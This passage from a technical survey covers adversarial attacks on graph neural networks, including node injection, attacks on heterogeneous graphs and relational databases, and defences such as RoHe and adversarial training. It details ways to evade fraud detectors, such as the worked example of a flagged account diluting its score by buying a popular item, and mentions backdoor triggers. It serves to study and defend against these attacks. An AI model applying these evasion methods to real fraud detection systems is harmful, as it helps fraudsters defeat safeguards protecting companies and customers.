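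An attacker cannot always link a fake node to any node they choose. Anyone can send a euro to a stranger, but a friend request on a social network has to be accepted. The methods below mostly do not account for this difference.

### G-NIA: one fake node with one link

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, tested how much damage one fake node with one link could do. Their first method, OPTI, optimises the node's features and link from scratch for each target. It fooled a GCN on every node of a graph of Reddit posts and on 98.6% of the nodes in a graph of Amazon products. Each attack took about 1.2 seconds.

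Their second method, G-NIA, trains a generator that can attack new targets without optimising again:

1. G-NIA takes the surrogate model's representation of the target, along with the surrogate's weights for the target's true class and for the wrong class it is most likely to predict.
2. A small neural network turns these into features for the fake node, scaled to the range found in the real data.
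3. A second network scores the target and its neighbours as places to attach the fake node. The new features are among its inputs, so the choice of link depends on them.
4. During training, G-NIA attaches the node, runs the surrogate and adjusts both networks to reduce the target's margin.

The choice in step 3 is discrete, so during training G-NIA adds random noise to the scores and turns them into something close to probabilities. The attacks on tables made a similar conversion for categories.

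The trained generator took about 0.0025 seconds per target. On targets it hadn't seen in training, it raised the GCN's error rate from 8.2% to 99.9% on Reddit and from 21.0% to 98.8% on the products graph. Its attacks also transferred from a surrogate GCN to two other types of GNN, which misclassified at least 94.6% of the targets on these graphs.

These numbers probably overstate the danger. Tao and colleagues sampled about 10,000 nodes from each of the two large graphs, and the Reddit sample averaged only 3.7 links per node. The full Reddit graph averages about 100, so a single fake neighbour would have far less influence there. G-NIA could also set each of the 602 numbers that describe a Reddit post anywhere within its range, and the test doesn't show that anyone could write a post with those numbers. On Citeseer, where each feature records whether a word is present, the transferred attack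 raised the two models' error rates only from 21.1% to 36.5% and from 19.9% to 28.9%.

### TDGIA: spreading fake nodes over many targets

An attacker with thousands of targets has to decide which of them deserve a link. TDGIA prefers targets with few links, and works in batches:

1. It trains a surrogate and uses the surrogate's predictions as labels, since the attacker doesn't know the true labels of the targets.
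2. It scores every target $v$ by
$$\mu_v = (\alpha p_v + 1 - \alpha)\left(\frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}} + \frac{k_2}{\deg(v)}\right),$$
where $p_v$ is the probability that the surrogate now gives to its original label, $\deg(v)$ is the number of links, and $\alpha$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are fixed weights.
3. It adds a batch of fake nodes and links them to the targets with the highest scores.
4. It optimises the fake nodes' features with gradients, then returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

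The two fractions in the score are the weights that common types of GNN give to a neighbour. With $k_1 = 0.9$, $k_2 = 0.1$ and $d = 100$, they add up to 0.114 for a target with two links and 0.007 for one with 200.

The factor with $p_v$ steers later batches away from targets the attack has already flipped. It also favours targets the model is confident about. This seems wasteful, because Geisler and colleagues showed that a shared budget usually flips more predictions when it is used on those close to the decision boundary.

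TDGIA chooses the fake nodes' features by minimising the average of $\max(r + \ln p_v, 0)^2$ over the targets. Like masked cross-entropy, this loss excludes targets on which the attack has already succeeded. Its gradient is 0 once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-r}$ (0.37 if $r = 1$), so it doesn't explode as $p_v$ approaches 0.

### KDD Cup 2020 and the Graph Robustness Benchmark

Node injection had its first large public test at the 2020 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. Hundreds of teams took part. The graph had 659,574 papers and 2.9 million links. Attackers tried to lower a hidden model's accuracy on 50,000 target papers by adding up to 500 fake papers with at most 100 links each.

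Zou and colleagues later ran the five best attacks and TDGIA against the 12 best defences. Accuracy, weighted towards the strongest defences, was 68.6% without an attack, 64.9% under the best competition entry and 60.5% under TDGIA. The defences made a large difference, since most of the top attacks could cut an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 68.4% to below 35%.

TDGIA may have benefited from hindsight. Most of the defences discarded nodes with close to 100 links, so Zou and colleagues limited each fake paper to 88. Even with this limit, which allowed at most 44,000 new links, or fewer than one per target, their attack did more than twice the damage of the best entry.

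Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, found a flaw in the competition's design. Defenders had the target papers, without labels, during training, so they could memorise the genuine nodes and treat everything else as fake. The benchmark hides the test nodes until training is over. Its five graphs range from 2,680 nodes to the same 659,574 papers, and it divides the test nodes into three groups by number of links.

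The table shows accuracy on the largest graph before and after TDGIA. The attacker could add 500 fake nodes when attacking one group and 1,500 when attacking all three. A graph attention network (GAT) is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Model | Fewest links | Most links | All test nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 59.9% → 42.4% | 75.8% → 75.0% | 68.0% → 56.6% |
| GAT with adversarial training | 59.7% → 59.5% | 75.9% → 75.8% | 67.9% → 67.7% |

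The undefended model lost the most accuracy on nodes with few links, which supports TDGIA's choice of targets. Adversarial training, here on graphs with fake nodes already added, prevented almost all of this loss. However, every attack in the benchmark used an ordinary GCN as its surrogate, and an attack designed against the defended model might have done better.

### HAO: making fake nodes resemble their neighbours

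Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, argue that injection is more powerful than rewiring in principle but easier to stop. They prove the first part for a GNN without nonlinear functions, like Nettack's surrogate. Suppose a rewiring attack adds an edge between A and D. An injection attack can instead create a node W, link it to both, and choose W's features so that A's prediction changes by the same amount. It can then improve W's features further, whereas the rewiring attack is stuck with D as it is. Injection can therefore do at least as much harm on the same budget. (The budgets count different things, though. For rewiring, each changed edge counts, while a fake node counts once even if it brings several edges.)

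This freedom is also a weakness, because W becomes less like A as PGD improves W's features. Chen and colleagues measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of features point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A defender can find the least similar pair of linked nodes in the clean graph and cut every link between nodes that are no more similar than that pair. Chen and colleagues prove that, with this filter, injection does no more harm than the rewiring attack it copied. The proof assumes that a node's features depend only on its class. Real graphs are less regular, and a filter may have to cut some genuine links too.

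Their remedy for the attacker is the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO), which rewards fake nodes for resembling their neighbours:

$$\max_{G'} \; L(f_\theta(G'), y) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{N_I} \sum_{u \in I} \text{sim}(r_u, X_u).$$

Here $I$ is the set of $N_I$ fake nodes, $X_u$ holds the features of node $u$, $r_u$ is a weighted sum of its neighbours' features, and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity matters.

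Suppose the target's features are (0.8, 0.6). A fake neighbour with features (−0.8, −0.6) has a similarity of −1 and gives an attack loss of 2.0. Another with features (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.6 and gives a loss of 1.2. An ordinary attack picks the first because its loss is higher. HAO adds the similarity, weighted by $\lambda$, to the loss. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 1.0 and 1.8, so HAO picks the second, which is less harmful but more likely to get past a filter.

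Chen and colleagues tested this on 38 models. The table gives the accuracy of the best model that filters by similarity and of the best model that adds extra protection, such as adversarial training.

| Graph | Defence | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Similarity filter | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% |
| Cora | Extra protection | 87.3% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| ogbn-arxiv | Similarity filter | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
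| ogbn-arxiv | Extra protection | 71.4% | 71.0% | 63.6% |

On both graphs, HAO reduced the accuracy of the similarity filters below that of a neural network that ignores links (61.8% on Cora and 52.5% on ogbn-arxiv). A filter tested only against ordinary injection would have seemed nearly perfect on Cora. HAO makes attacks somewhat less damaging to undefended models, and its average benefit to the attacker across all 38 models was small. TDGIA reduced average accuracy on Cora to 66.9% without HAO and 65.2% with it.

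Fake nodes can stand out by their number of links as well as their features. *GANI* (2022) points out that injection attacks usually give every fake node the same number of links, such as the average for the graph. The KDD Cup defences that discarded nodes with about 100 links exploited a similar pattern.

### MonTi: gangs against fraud detectors

Fraudsters often work in groups, and many companies design their fraud models on the assumption that fraudsters will disguise themselves. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that add fake nodes so that a detector classifies all their members as legitimate at once. They describe their work as the first study of attacks on GNN-based fraud detectors.

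Their attack, MonTi, first selects promising nodes near the gang. A transformer (the type of network behind large language models) then processes the gang's members, these nearby nodes and a set of blank fake nodes together. It outputs features for all the fake nodes and a score for every possible link. Each fake node gets one link to a gang member, and the rest of the budget goes to the highest-scoring links, so some fake nodes can have many more links than others.

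G-NIA chooses a fake node's features before its links. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) also warns that this order may weaken the coordination between the two. MonTi avoids this by producing features and links together.

Choi and colleagues used three real datasets: news articles linked by the Twitter users who shared them, Yelp reviews, and medical insurance claims. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that three specialised detectors missed, before and after an attack that used an ordinary GCN as its surrogate.

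| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 48.0% → 88.4% | 55.6% → 89.4% | 21.7% → 41.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 29.8% → 55.6% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 28.0% → 29.6% |
| Insurance claims | 16.4% → 18.6% | 16.2% → 19.8% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The threat depends on the detector and the data. On the Yelp reviews, attacking CARE-GNN with CARE-GNN itself as the surrogate raised its miss rate to only 31.9%, much lower than the rate when a GCN was the surrogate. The failed gradient attack made a vulnerable model look safe, as CAPGD did on the botnet data.

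The attack helped large gangs most. CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 55.0% to 98.7% for news gangs with more than 1,000 members and direct neighbours, and from 48.0% to 58.7% for those with ten or fewer. Larger gangs could add more fake nodes, which may explain part of the difference.

In a further test, Choi and colleagues replaced MonTi's optimised features with features copied from random real articles. CARE-GNN still missed 78.2% of the fraudulent articles, compared with 88.8% under the full attack. GAGA's miss rate fell much further, from 43.7% to 25.7%. This suggests that a gang could do a lot of damage against some detectors with ordinary-looking content, although MonTi still chose the links in this test.

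### Attacks that need less access

Several recent attacks try to avoid using the target model's gradients. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) attacks GNNs that use a language model to process each node's text. It uses an evolutionary search, as MOEVA does for tables. It reduced one such model's accuracy on Cora to 74.0% at an injection rate of 1% and to 62.0% at 5%.

The attack in *PEANUT* (2026) needs no surrogate model, training or repeated optimisation, so it is quick to use against a deployed model. But it needs the model's embeddings, which are its internal representations of each node. An employee or business partner might have these, while the fraudster targeting the payments company can see only whether his account has been flagged.

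### Fake accounts on real services

Real attackers use fake accounts. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that staff at Sunday Riley, a cosmetics company, had used fake accounts to review its products on the retailer Sephora's website. After Sephora removed some of the reviews, Sunday Riley allegedly started using a virtual private network to hide where they came from. The Commission also accused Devumi of selling fake followers on social networks, and both companies settled.

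The datasets used by Choi and colleagues label 6,656 of 45,900 Yelp reviews and 1,264 of 122,792 insurance claims as fraudulent. These counts can't include fraud that nobody caught.

Such cases show that attackers can create nodes, buy links in bulk and change tactics when a service removes their work, so injection is a more realistic assumption than free rewiring. They don't show that anyone trained a surrogate or computed a gradient. To respond as alleged, Sunday Riley only needed to know that its reviews had disappeared, and the case doesn't reveal whether Sephora used a GNN. However, a fake account designed with gradients might look like any other, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

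For the payments company, the price of a fake account may matter more than the attacker's technique. If forged documents for a new customer cost €20, A's owner could afford two fake accounts on his €50 budget, and one with a score below 0.2 would remove his flag. But he could also remove it by sending €1 to D. On a review site with free registration, an attacker could keep opening accounts until an attack worked.

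## Attacking heterogeneous graphs and relational databases

Most of the attacks so far treat all nodes and edges alike. An online marketplace, however, has users, items and shops as nodes, and purchases and listings as edges. A purchase can link a user to an item but not to another user, so many of the edges a rewiring attack would consider are impossible. Node and edge types also change how a model gathers information, which can make a single false edge much more harmful.

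### How one purchase can bring in 97 neighbours

Many heterogeneous GNNs gather information along meta-paths, which are fixed sequences of node types. For example, user–item–user connects users who bought the same item, and user–item–shop–item–user connects users who bought from the same shop. The model treats the nodes at the two ends of a path as direct neighbours and skips the nodes in between.

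The heterogeneous graph attention network (HAN), the usual target in this research, first combines the neighbours on each meta-path $\Phi$ and then combines the meta-paths:

$$z_v^{\Phi} = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_v^{\Phi}} a_{vu}^{\Phi}\, h_u, \qquad z_v = \sum_{\Phi} \beta_{\Phi}\, z_v^{\Phi}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_v^{\Phi}$ is the set of nodes that $v$ reaches along the meta-path, including $v$ itself because a path can return the way it came. The features of node $u$ are $h_u$, and $a$ and $\beta$ are the attention weights on each neighbour and each meta-path, respectively.

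Suppose the marketplace looks for accounts that post fake reviews and flags any with a value above 0.5. Account F has a suspicion score of 0.9. It bought a lamp, which G (0.8) also bought, and a rug, which H (0.7) also bought. If all neighbours on the user–item–user path count equally, F's value is $(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8$, and the model flags it.

F then buys a phone cable that has 97 other buyers, all honest and each scoring 0.1. F now has 100 neighbours including itself, and its value falls to $(2.4 + 9.7)/100 = 0.12$. The purchase added only one edge, but the cable is a hub (a node with many edges), so its other buyers now account for 97% of the weight in F's average.

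A model that passes messages one link at a time would be harder to fool. It would first average the values of each item's buyers, giving 0.85 for the lamp, 0.80 for the rug and 0.11 for the cable. F's value would be the average of these three, 0.59, so F would stay flagged. The cable is one of F's three items, so it gets only a third of the weight however many people buy it.

### RoHe: removing neighbours who arrive through a hub

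In *Robust Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed that this weakness is serious in practice. On ACM, a network of papers, authors and subjects, their attack lowered a GCN's accuracy by about 3 points and that of three heterogeneous GNNs by an average of 28. The attack tended to link papers to prolific authors. In one case, it linked a wireless communication paper with six neighbours to the data-mining researcher Jiawei Han, who had 63 papers in the dataset.

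HAN's attention should help by giving less weight to neighbours with different features, but it can't exclude them entirely, because it computes the weights with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero. If each of the 97 strangers gets a tenth of the weight that F, G and H each get, the strangers together still get 76% of the total, and F's value is 0.27.

Zhang and colleagues' defence, RoHe, adds an attention purifier that scores each neighbour and discards the least trustworthy:

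1. It computes the probability that a random walk along the meta-path goes from the target to that neighbour. A walk from F picks the cable one time in three, then picks a particular stranger from its 98 buyers, so the probability is $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{98} = \frac{1}{294}$. For G it is $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$.
2. It multiplies this probability by the similarity of the two nodes' features, so a neighbour needs both a strong connection and similar features to score well.
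3. It keeps the $T$ neighbours with the highest scores and sets the others' attention weights to exactly zero.

In general, the probabilities for a meta-path of $l$ relations are

$$P^{\Phi} = P^{R_1} P^{R_2} \cdots P^{R_l}, \qquad P^{R_i} = D_{R_i}^{-1} M_{R_i},$$

where $M_{R_i}$ records which nodes relation $R_i$ links and $D_{R_i}$ holds their numbers of links. If $T = 3$ and G's similarity to F is 0.8, G scores 0.13. A stranger with a similarity of 1 would score only 0.003. The purifier keeps F, G and H, and F's value returns to 0.8 if the three count equally.

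Zhang and colleagues attacked 500 nodes in each of three academic networks. The table shows the share of those nodes that HAN classified correctly, with and without RoHe.

| Graph | Model | No attack | 1 false edge | 3 false edges | 5 false edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | HAN | 92.6% | 52.8% | 33.0% | 24.0% |
| ACM | HAN with RoHe | 92.0% | 90.4% | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| DBLP | HAN | 94.2% | 33.2% | 9.6% | 6.0% |
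| DBLP | HAN with RoHe | 94.2% | 93.6% | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| Aminer | HAN | 88.2% | 34.6% | 13.4% | 10.2% |
| Aminer | HAN with RoHe | 83.8% | 84.0% | 81.2% | 80.2% |

HAN was more fragile on DBLP than on ACM, probably because all three of its DBLP meta-paths used the author–paper links that the attacker could change. On ACM, it also had a meta-path through subjects, which the attacker couldn't change. A marketplace could get similar protection by including a relation that is hard to fake.

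Most of the protection against larger attacks came from discarding neighbours. After five false edges on ACM, HAN kept 87.0% accuracy when it discarded neighbours by feature similarity alone, but 30.4% when it used the walk probabilities without discarding any. The probabilities helped to choose which neighbours to discard. On DBLP, the full method kept 80.8% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for discarding by similarity alone.

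RoHe also worked for MAGNN, another model based on meta-paths. When an attack added five false edges, RoHe raised MAGNN's accuracy on ACM from 58.9% to 90.9%. A third model, GTN, used so much memory that Zhang and colleagues could add only the walk probabilities to it. Its accuracy on DBLP rose from 12.8% to just 17.2%.

These tests probably overstate RoHe's strength, because the attack was not designed to get past the purifier. An attacker who knew about RoHe would avoid popular items. Suppose F buys a mug and a vase instead of the cable, each with one other buyer, who is honest. The walk reaches these two buyers as often as it reaches G and H. If their features resemble F's more closely than G's and H's do, the purifier keeps them and discards G and H. F's value is then $(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.37$, and F is no longer flagged.

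### HGAttack: choosing among types of edge

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *HGAttack* that the attack used to test RoHe was too weak. That attack worked with one meta-path and required the attacker to choose an edge type in advance. HGAttack, a gray-box attack, compares all the edge types that the target can have.

HGAttack builds its surrogate by multiplying adjacency matrices. If $A$ records which user bought which item, then $A A^{\top}$ counts the items each pair of users shares, which gives a graph for the user–item–user meta-path. The surrogate runs a separate GCN on the graph for each meta-path and combines the results with learned weights. Because the product is differentiable, the attack can compute a gradient for every purchase F could make.

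The attack then multiplies each gradient by the overall size of the gradients for that type of edge:

$$\hat{g}_{rij} = \|g_r\|\, g_{rij}.$$

Suppose the best new purchase has a gradient of 0.3 and the best new link to a shop has a gradient of 0.4. Multiplying these by the overall sizes, 2 for purchases and 1 for shop links, gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the attack adds the purchase. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats, changing one edge at a time, until it has used its budget.

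With one edge on the ACM dataset, HGAttack cut HAN's accuracy from 91.2% to 16.2%, while the attack from the RoHe tests left it at 60.6%. The accuracy of HGT, a model that passes messages one link at a time, fell only from 92.2% to 79.4%. This fits the marketplace example, where the cable had much less influence without the meta-path.

The weighting itself had mixed results. Against HGT on IMDB, a network of films, directors and actors, it strengthened the attack with five edges, lowering accuracy from 24.0% to 14.2%, but weakened it with one edge, raising accuracy from 18.4% to 25.2%. On DBLP it made little difference.

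HGAttack barely affected RoHe on ACM, where accuracy was still 89.4% after five edge changes. An older gradient attack, which ignores types and wasn't designed to exploit RoHe, cut accuracy from 91.0% to 76.0% with three changes. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to the older attack's choice of authors with few papers, whom RoHe trusts.

Zhao and colleagues also question whether hubs matter as much as the RoHe study suggests. They measured what share of the nodes chosen by HGAttack had more edges than 90% of nodes in the original graph. The share was 99.9% on ACM, 45.7% on IMDB and 18.6% on DBLP, and they conclude that there is no clear general preference for hubs. But a random choice would pick such nodes at most about 10% of the time, so the attack seems to favour hubs on all three graphs, though only slightly on DBLP.

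### HeteroKRLAttack: trial and error with a shortlist

An attacker who can't build a good surrogate can learn from the model's outputs instead, as RL-S2V does on ordinary graphs. *Top K Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Attacks on Heterogeneous Graph Node Classification* (Gao and Xiao, 2024) adapts this idea to heterogeneous graphs in an attack called HeteroKRLAttack. The attack first chooses a type of node, such as author, and then a node of that type. It adds an edge between this node and the target, or deletes the edge if there already is one. During training it receives a reward of 10 if the prediction becomes wrong, and otherwise a reward equal to the model's loss. It therefore needs the model's output probabilities as well as its predicted labels.

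The learned choice is often nearly right, so HeteroKRLAttack also tries similar nodes. It represents each node by a list of numbers that describes its position in the graph, finds the nodes closest to its choice, and tests them on the model. The standard shortlist is 0.5% of the nodes of the chosen type, or about 87 candidates for the 17,351 authors in this study's version of ACM.

With one edit, the attack cut HAN's accuracy on ACM from 96% to 33%, compared with 56% without the shortlist. With five edits on IMDB, accuracy fell from 73% to 1%.

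These results are hard to compare with those of other attacks because HAN was the only target, and Gao and Xiao compared their method only with simple edits, such as random ones. On ACM, randomly deleting edges with a budget of five cut accuracy from 96% to 39%. The average paper had only about four links, so part of HAN's apparent fragility may come from papers losing most of their neighbours.

### HeTa: adding fake nodes one relation at a time

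In *HeTa* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for weaknesses that different models share. They removed one relation at a time from the ACM dataset and measured the effect on four heterogeneous GNNs. All four depended most on author–paper links, whose removal lowered performance by up to 23.6%, compared with at most 2.8% for paper–term links.

HeTa's surrogate therefore learns a weight for each relation, and the attack starts with the relation that has the largest weight. It adds a fake node to that relation, uses gradients to choose the node's links, and then divides the relation's weight by a fixed penalty so that it also targets other relations. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a penalty of 1.8, the largest weight falls to 0.28 after the first step. The attack next targets the relation with a weight of 0.3, which falls to 0.17, and then returns to the first relation.

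By adding fake nodes amounting to 1% of the graph, HeTa reduced accuracy on ACM from 90.5% to 55.8% for HAN, from 93.7% to 70.2% for SimpleHGN, from 88.4% to 75.2% for RGCN and from 90.8% to 80.1% for HGT. It lowered each model's accuracy more than any competing attack in the study. HeTa is a gray-box attack in the terms used here because its surrogate trains on the clean graph and its labels, although Wang and colleagues call it black-box.

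HeTa's generator of fake nodes can also be reused on a different graph. Wang and colleagues trained it on ACM, then retrained only the surrogate for IMDB. The attack was nearly as strong as one trained entirely on IMDB, particularly against RGCN and HGT. An attacker could therefore do some of the preparation on public data, but would still need enough of the target graph to train the surrogate.

HeTa randomly picks which end of the relation the fake node belongs to. In a marketplace, it might add a fake user in one step and a fake shop in another, as if both were equally easy to create. A fraudster who could open user accounts freely but needed documents to register a shop would want an attack that accounted for this difference.

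### Blackknife: swapping links without querying the model

The attacker in *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) knows much less, and sees only the targets' immediate neighbours and a limited set of other nodes that could be linked to them. In an earlier version, the attacker could also query the model for its predicted label fewer than ten times per target. The current version doesn't query the model.

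Both versions use the known labels of a batch of targets to train a surrogate on the small part of the graph that the attacker can see. This seems feasible because a separate model that used only immediate neighbours correctly classified 91.8% of the test nodes on ACM, 79.5% on DBLP and 56.4% on IMDB.

Blackknife then swaps links, adding one of the same type for each one it deletes. Each target keeps the same number of links of every type, so a test based only on the targets' degrees can't detect the attack. The current version also favours links between similar nodes and trains a classifier to recognise suspicious neighbourhoods so it can avoid producing them. On IMDB, favouring similarity more strongly made the attack less successful.

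With a budget of three edits, the earlier version of Blackknife succeeded against HGT on 70% of targets on ACM, 82% on DBLP and 98% on IMDB. It was weaker in some cases, such as against RE-GNN on IMDB, where it succeeded on 23%. The earlier version used label queries, so these figures don't measure the current version.

The comparison with HGAttack in these tests looks unreliable. HGAttack had a 0% success rate against HAN on ACM, but Zhao and colleagues reported that it cut HAN's accuracy to 13.8% by changing three edges. Differences in the set-up probably explain more of this gap than Blackknife's method does.

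Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Blackknife needs a batch of observable targets with known labels, which a lone fraudster might not have. It also can't account for defences that clean the graph using information the attacker can't see. Swapping is also a problem for fraud, because a shopper may be able to return one item and buy another, but payments customers can't delete old transfers.

### What the five attacks need, and how large their graphs were

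The table compares the attacks on HAN and ACM, a combination that all five studies tested.

| Attack | What the attacker has | How it chooses changes | Effect on HAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the RoHe study | The graph and labels | Gradients for one type of edge | 92.6% → 52.8% with one edge |
| HGAttack | The graph and training labels | Gradients, weighted by type of edge | 91.2% → 16.2% with one edge |
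| HeteroKRLAttack | The graph and the model's output probabilities | Trial and error, then a shortlist | 96% → 33% with one edit |
| HeTa | The graph and labels | Fake nodes, one relation at a time | 90.5% → 55.8% with 1% fake nodes |
| Blackknife (earlier version) | Targets' neighbours and labels, and fewer than ten predictions per target | Swaps links of the same type | 70% of attacks succeed with a budget of three edits |

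The effects can be compared only roughly, because the papers use different budgets and different versions of ACM. HGAttack's version has about 9,000 nodes, Blackknife's has 11,252 and HeteroKRLAttack's has 21,529.

None of these studies reports a test on a large graph. The largest graph whose size they give is Blackknife's version of DBLP, with 26,198 nodes. HGAttack used 7.8 GB of memory on a graph of about the same size, and the older gradient attack that ignores types couldn't run on that graph with 16 GB.

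Meta-paths make the memory problem worse. If 10,000 users buy the same cable, the original graph needs 10,000 edges, but the user–item–user graph needs about 50 million, one for each pair of buyers. An attack on a real marketplace would probably have to sample these pairs or avoid building the meta-path graph.

Attackers can also corrupt heterogeneous GNNs during training. HeteroBA and HeteroHBA are backdoor attacks, a form of poisoning in which the attacker plants a trigger in the training data. The model learns to give the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger is present, and otherwise behaves normally. In the marketplace, the trigger could be a purchase from one particular shop.

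### Turning a database into a graph with dates

When a relational database becomes a graph, its rows become nodes linked by foreign keys, and many of these nodes carry a date. Companies often use models of such graphs for forecasting, and a model that predicts next month's fraud can use only rows that exist today. A fraudster who wants to influence the prediction must therefore add transfers before the company makes it, and usually can't backdate them.

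Because each transfer is a node in this graph, accounts are further apart than in the simple graph of accounts. *A Fair Benchmarking of Deep Relational Database Learning Models* (2026) measures distance in hops, where each hop follows one key from one row to another. If A pays D, D is two hops from A, because the path goes through the transfer. If A pays a shop, the shop's other customers are four hops from A.

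The benchmark uses data at most two hops from each row. A model with this limit would include the shop but not its customers, so A couldn't use the shop as a hub to bring them into the model's input. The limit would also hide genuine patterns, such as a gang whose members all pay the same account.

### Which changes a database permits

An attack on an ordinary graph can usually add an edge between any two nodes. A database is stricter:

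- **Valid keys.** A foreign key must point to an existing row in the right table. A transfer's receiver must be an account, and can't be a customer or another transfer.
- **One target per key.** Each foreign key holds a single value, so a transfer can't have two receivers. An attacker can't add an edge for a key that is already filled without removing the old one. Any number of transfers can still point to the same account, so hubs remain possible.
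- **Functional dependencies.** Some columns determine others. If the transfer table also stores the receiver's country, two transfers to the same account must show the same country. (A denial constraint can express this rule.)

The payments company's transfer table might contain the original row below. The other two rows show changes that an attacker might try.

| Change | Transfer | Sender | Receiver | Receiver's country | Amount |
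|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | A | B | France | €50 |
| Permitted: add a row | 8 | A | D | Poland | €1 |
| Forbidden: change the receiver | 7 | A | D | France | €50 |

D is an existing account registered in Poland. The new row has an unused transfer number, valid keys and the right country, so the database accepts it. The row adds one node and two edges to the graph.

The altered row also has valid keys and exactly one receiver, so a program that checked only the graph's structure would accept it. But the row breaks the functional dependency because D's country is Poland. Changing the country as well would satisfy the dependency, but the company's rules would still forbid the edit, since customers can't change past transfers.

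A foreign key behaves much like a categorical column with one category for every row it could point to. Attacks on databases can therefore borrow the category probabilities used for tables. Let $p_{ij}$ be the weight with which key $i$ points to row $j$, and let $o(i)$ be the row it originally pointed to. An attacker who may redirect up to $B$ keys can search over weights that satisfy

$$p_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j p_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i \big(1 - p_{i,o(i)}\big) \le B.$$

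The middle condition preserves one target per key. PR-BCD's usual projection limits only the total number of changes, so it could give a transfer two receivers or none. After choosing a target for each key, the attack also has to update the columns that depend on that target, such as the country.

### Early tests on a Formula 1 database

In July 2026, Gany, Cautis and Maniu tested seven heuristics for attacking a relational database. They used rel-f1, the Formula 1 database in the RelBench benchmark, and found clearer gains on regression than on classification tasks.

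This doesn't necessarily mean that regression models are more fragile. Regression error changes with even a slight shift in a prediction, while a classification score may stay the same until a prediction crosses a threshold or overtakes another in a ranking.

The rel-f1 models also have little accuracy for an attack to destroy. On a task about drivers' positions, the best model reported in *RelBench v2* (2026) had a test $R^2$ of 0.068, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. An attack can still push $R^2$ below 0, but damage on a task this hard is weak evidence of how a more accurate model would respond.

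Database size is another limitation. According to *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026), rel-f1 has 9 tables, 74,063 rows and 169,421 filled foreign keys. Another RelBench database, rel-stack, from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, has 4.2 million rows and 5.8 million filled keys. One GAT in that study couldn't process the whole rel-stack graph at once in 80 GB of memory. Gradient attacks on databases of this size would need to work on samples, as PR-BCD does.

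### Payment networks with repeated transfers

Payment networks are multigraphs because two accounts can have many transfers between them. An ordinary adjacency matrix can record how many transfers account A made to account B, but not the amount and time of each.

Incidence matrices keep repeated transfers between the same accounts separate by giving each transfer its own column. The matrix $S$ has a 1 in the row of the account that sent the transfer, and $R$ has a 1 in the row of the account that received it. Each column of either matrix contains exactly one 1 because the database allows only one target per key. The product $SR^{\top}$ gives the number of transfers from each account to each other account. An attack can add a transfer by adding a column to both matrices, without changing existing transfers between the same accounts.

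An attacker may also want to preserve patterns that investigators look for. Money launderers sometimes send funds in a circle, for instance from A to B to C and back to A. If no account pays itself, the number of circles of three transfers is

$$c_3 = \frac{1}{3}\,\text{tr}\big((SR^{\top})^3\big),$$

where tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. The attack can subtract a penalty from its loss when this number changes. The formula also works for fractional transfers, so the penalty has a gradient. But the penalty protects only the total. An attack could break up one gang's circle and create another among innocent accounts, and $c_3$ would stay the same.

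Researchers have combined limits on such patterns with PR-BCD's block sampling and tested the combination on synthetic transactions that IBM generated for research on money laundering. The learned attacks reduced detection accuracy substantially more than changes made without learning did, and adversarial training restored robustness.

These results are encouraging for defenders, but the behaviour of both the criminals and the honest customers was simulated. The simulated criminals may follow a few recognisable patterns, which would make it easier for a detector to learn what an attack leaves unchanged. Real launderers could change their methods after the detector was trained.

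## Adversarial training on tables and graphs

The detector for simulated payments recovered through adversarial training, which uses an inner attack to alter the training data before each update. Any attack from the earlier sections can in principle serve as the inner attack, but many take too much computation to be practical. The wrong attack can also produce a model that looks robust because it has learned something useless.

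### What an inner attack costs

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which computes the predictions and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on each weight. Each step of a gradient attack needs another forward and backward pass to compute how the loss depends on the inputs. Training against a ten-step attack therefore takes eleven pairs of passes per update instead of one, so a model that normally trains in an hour would need about eleven hours.

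An attack on a table also has to keep each record valid. Recomputing a total after every step takes almost no time, but a rule that is not an equation may need a solver like CaFA's for every record at every update. Search attacks need far more computation than gradient attacks. MOEVA makes about 10,000 predictions per record, so attacking 40,000 customers once would take 400 million predictions, and the company would have to repeat this as the model changed. Ten steps of CAPGD and a model update would take 440,000 pairs of forward and backward passes for the same customers.

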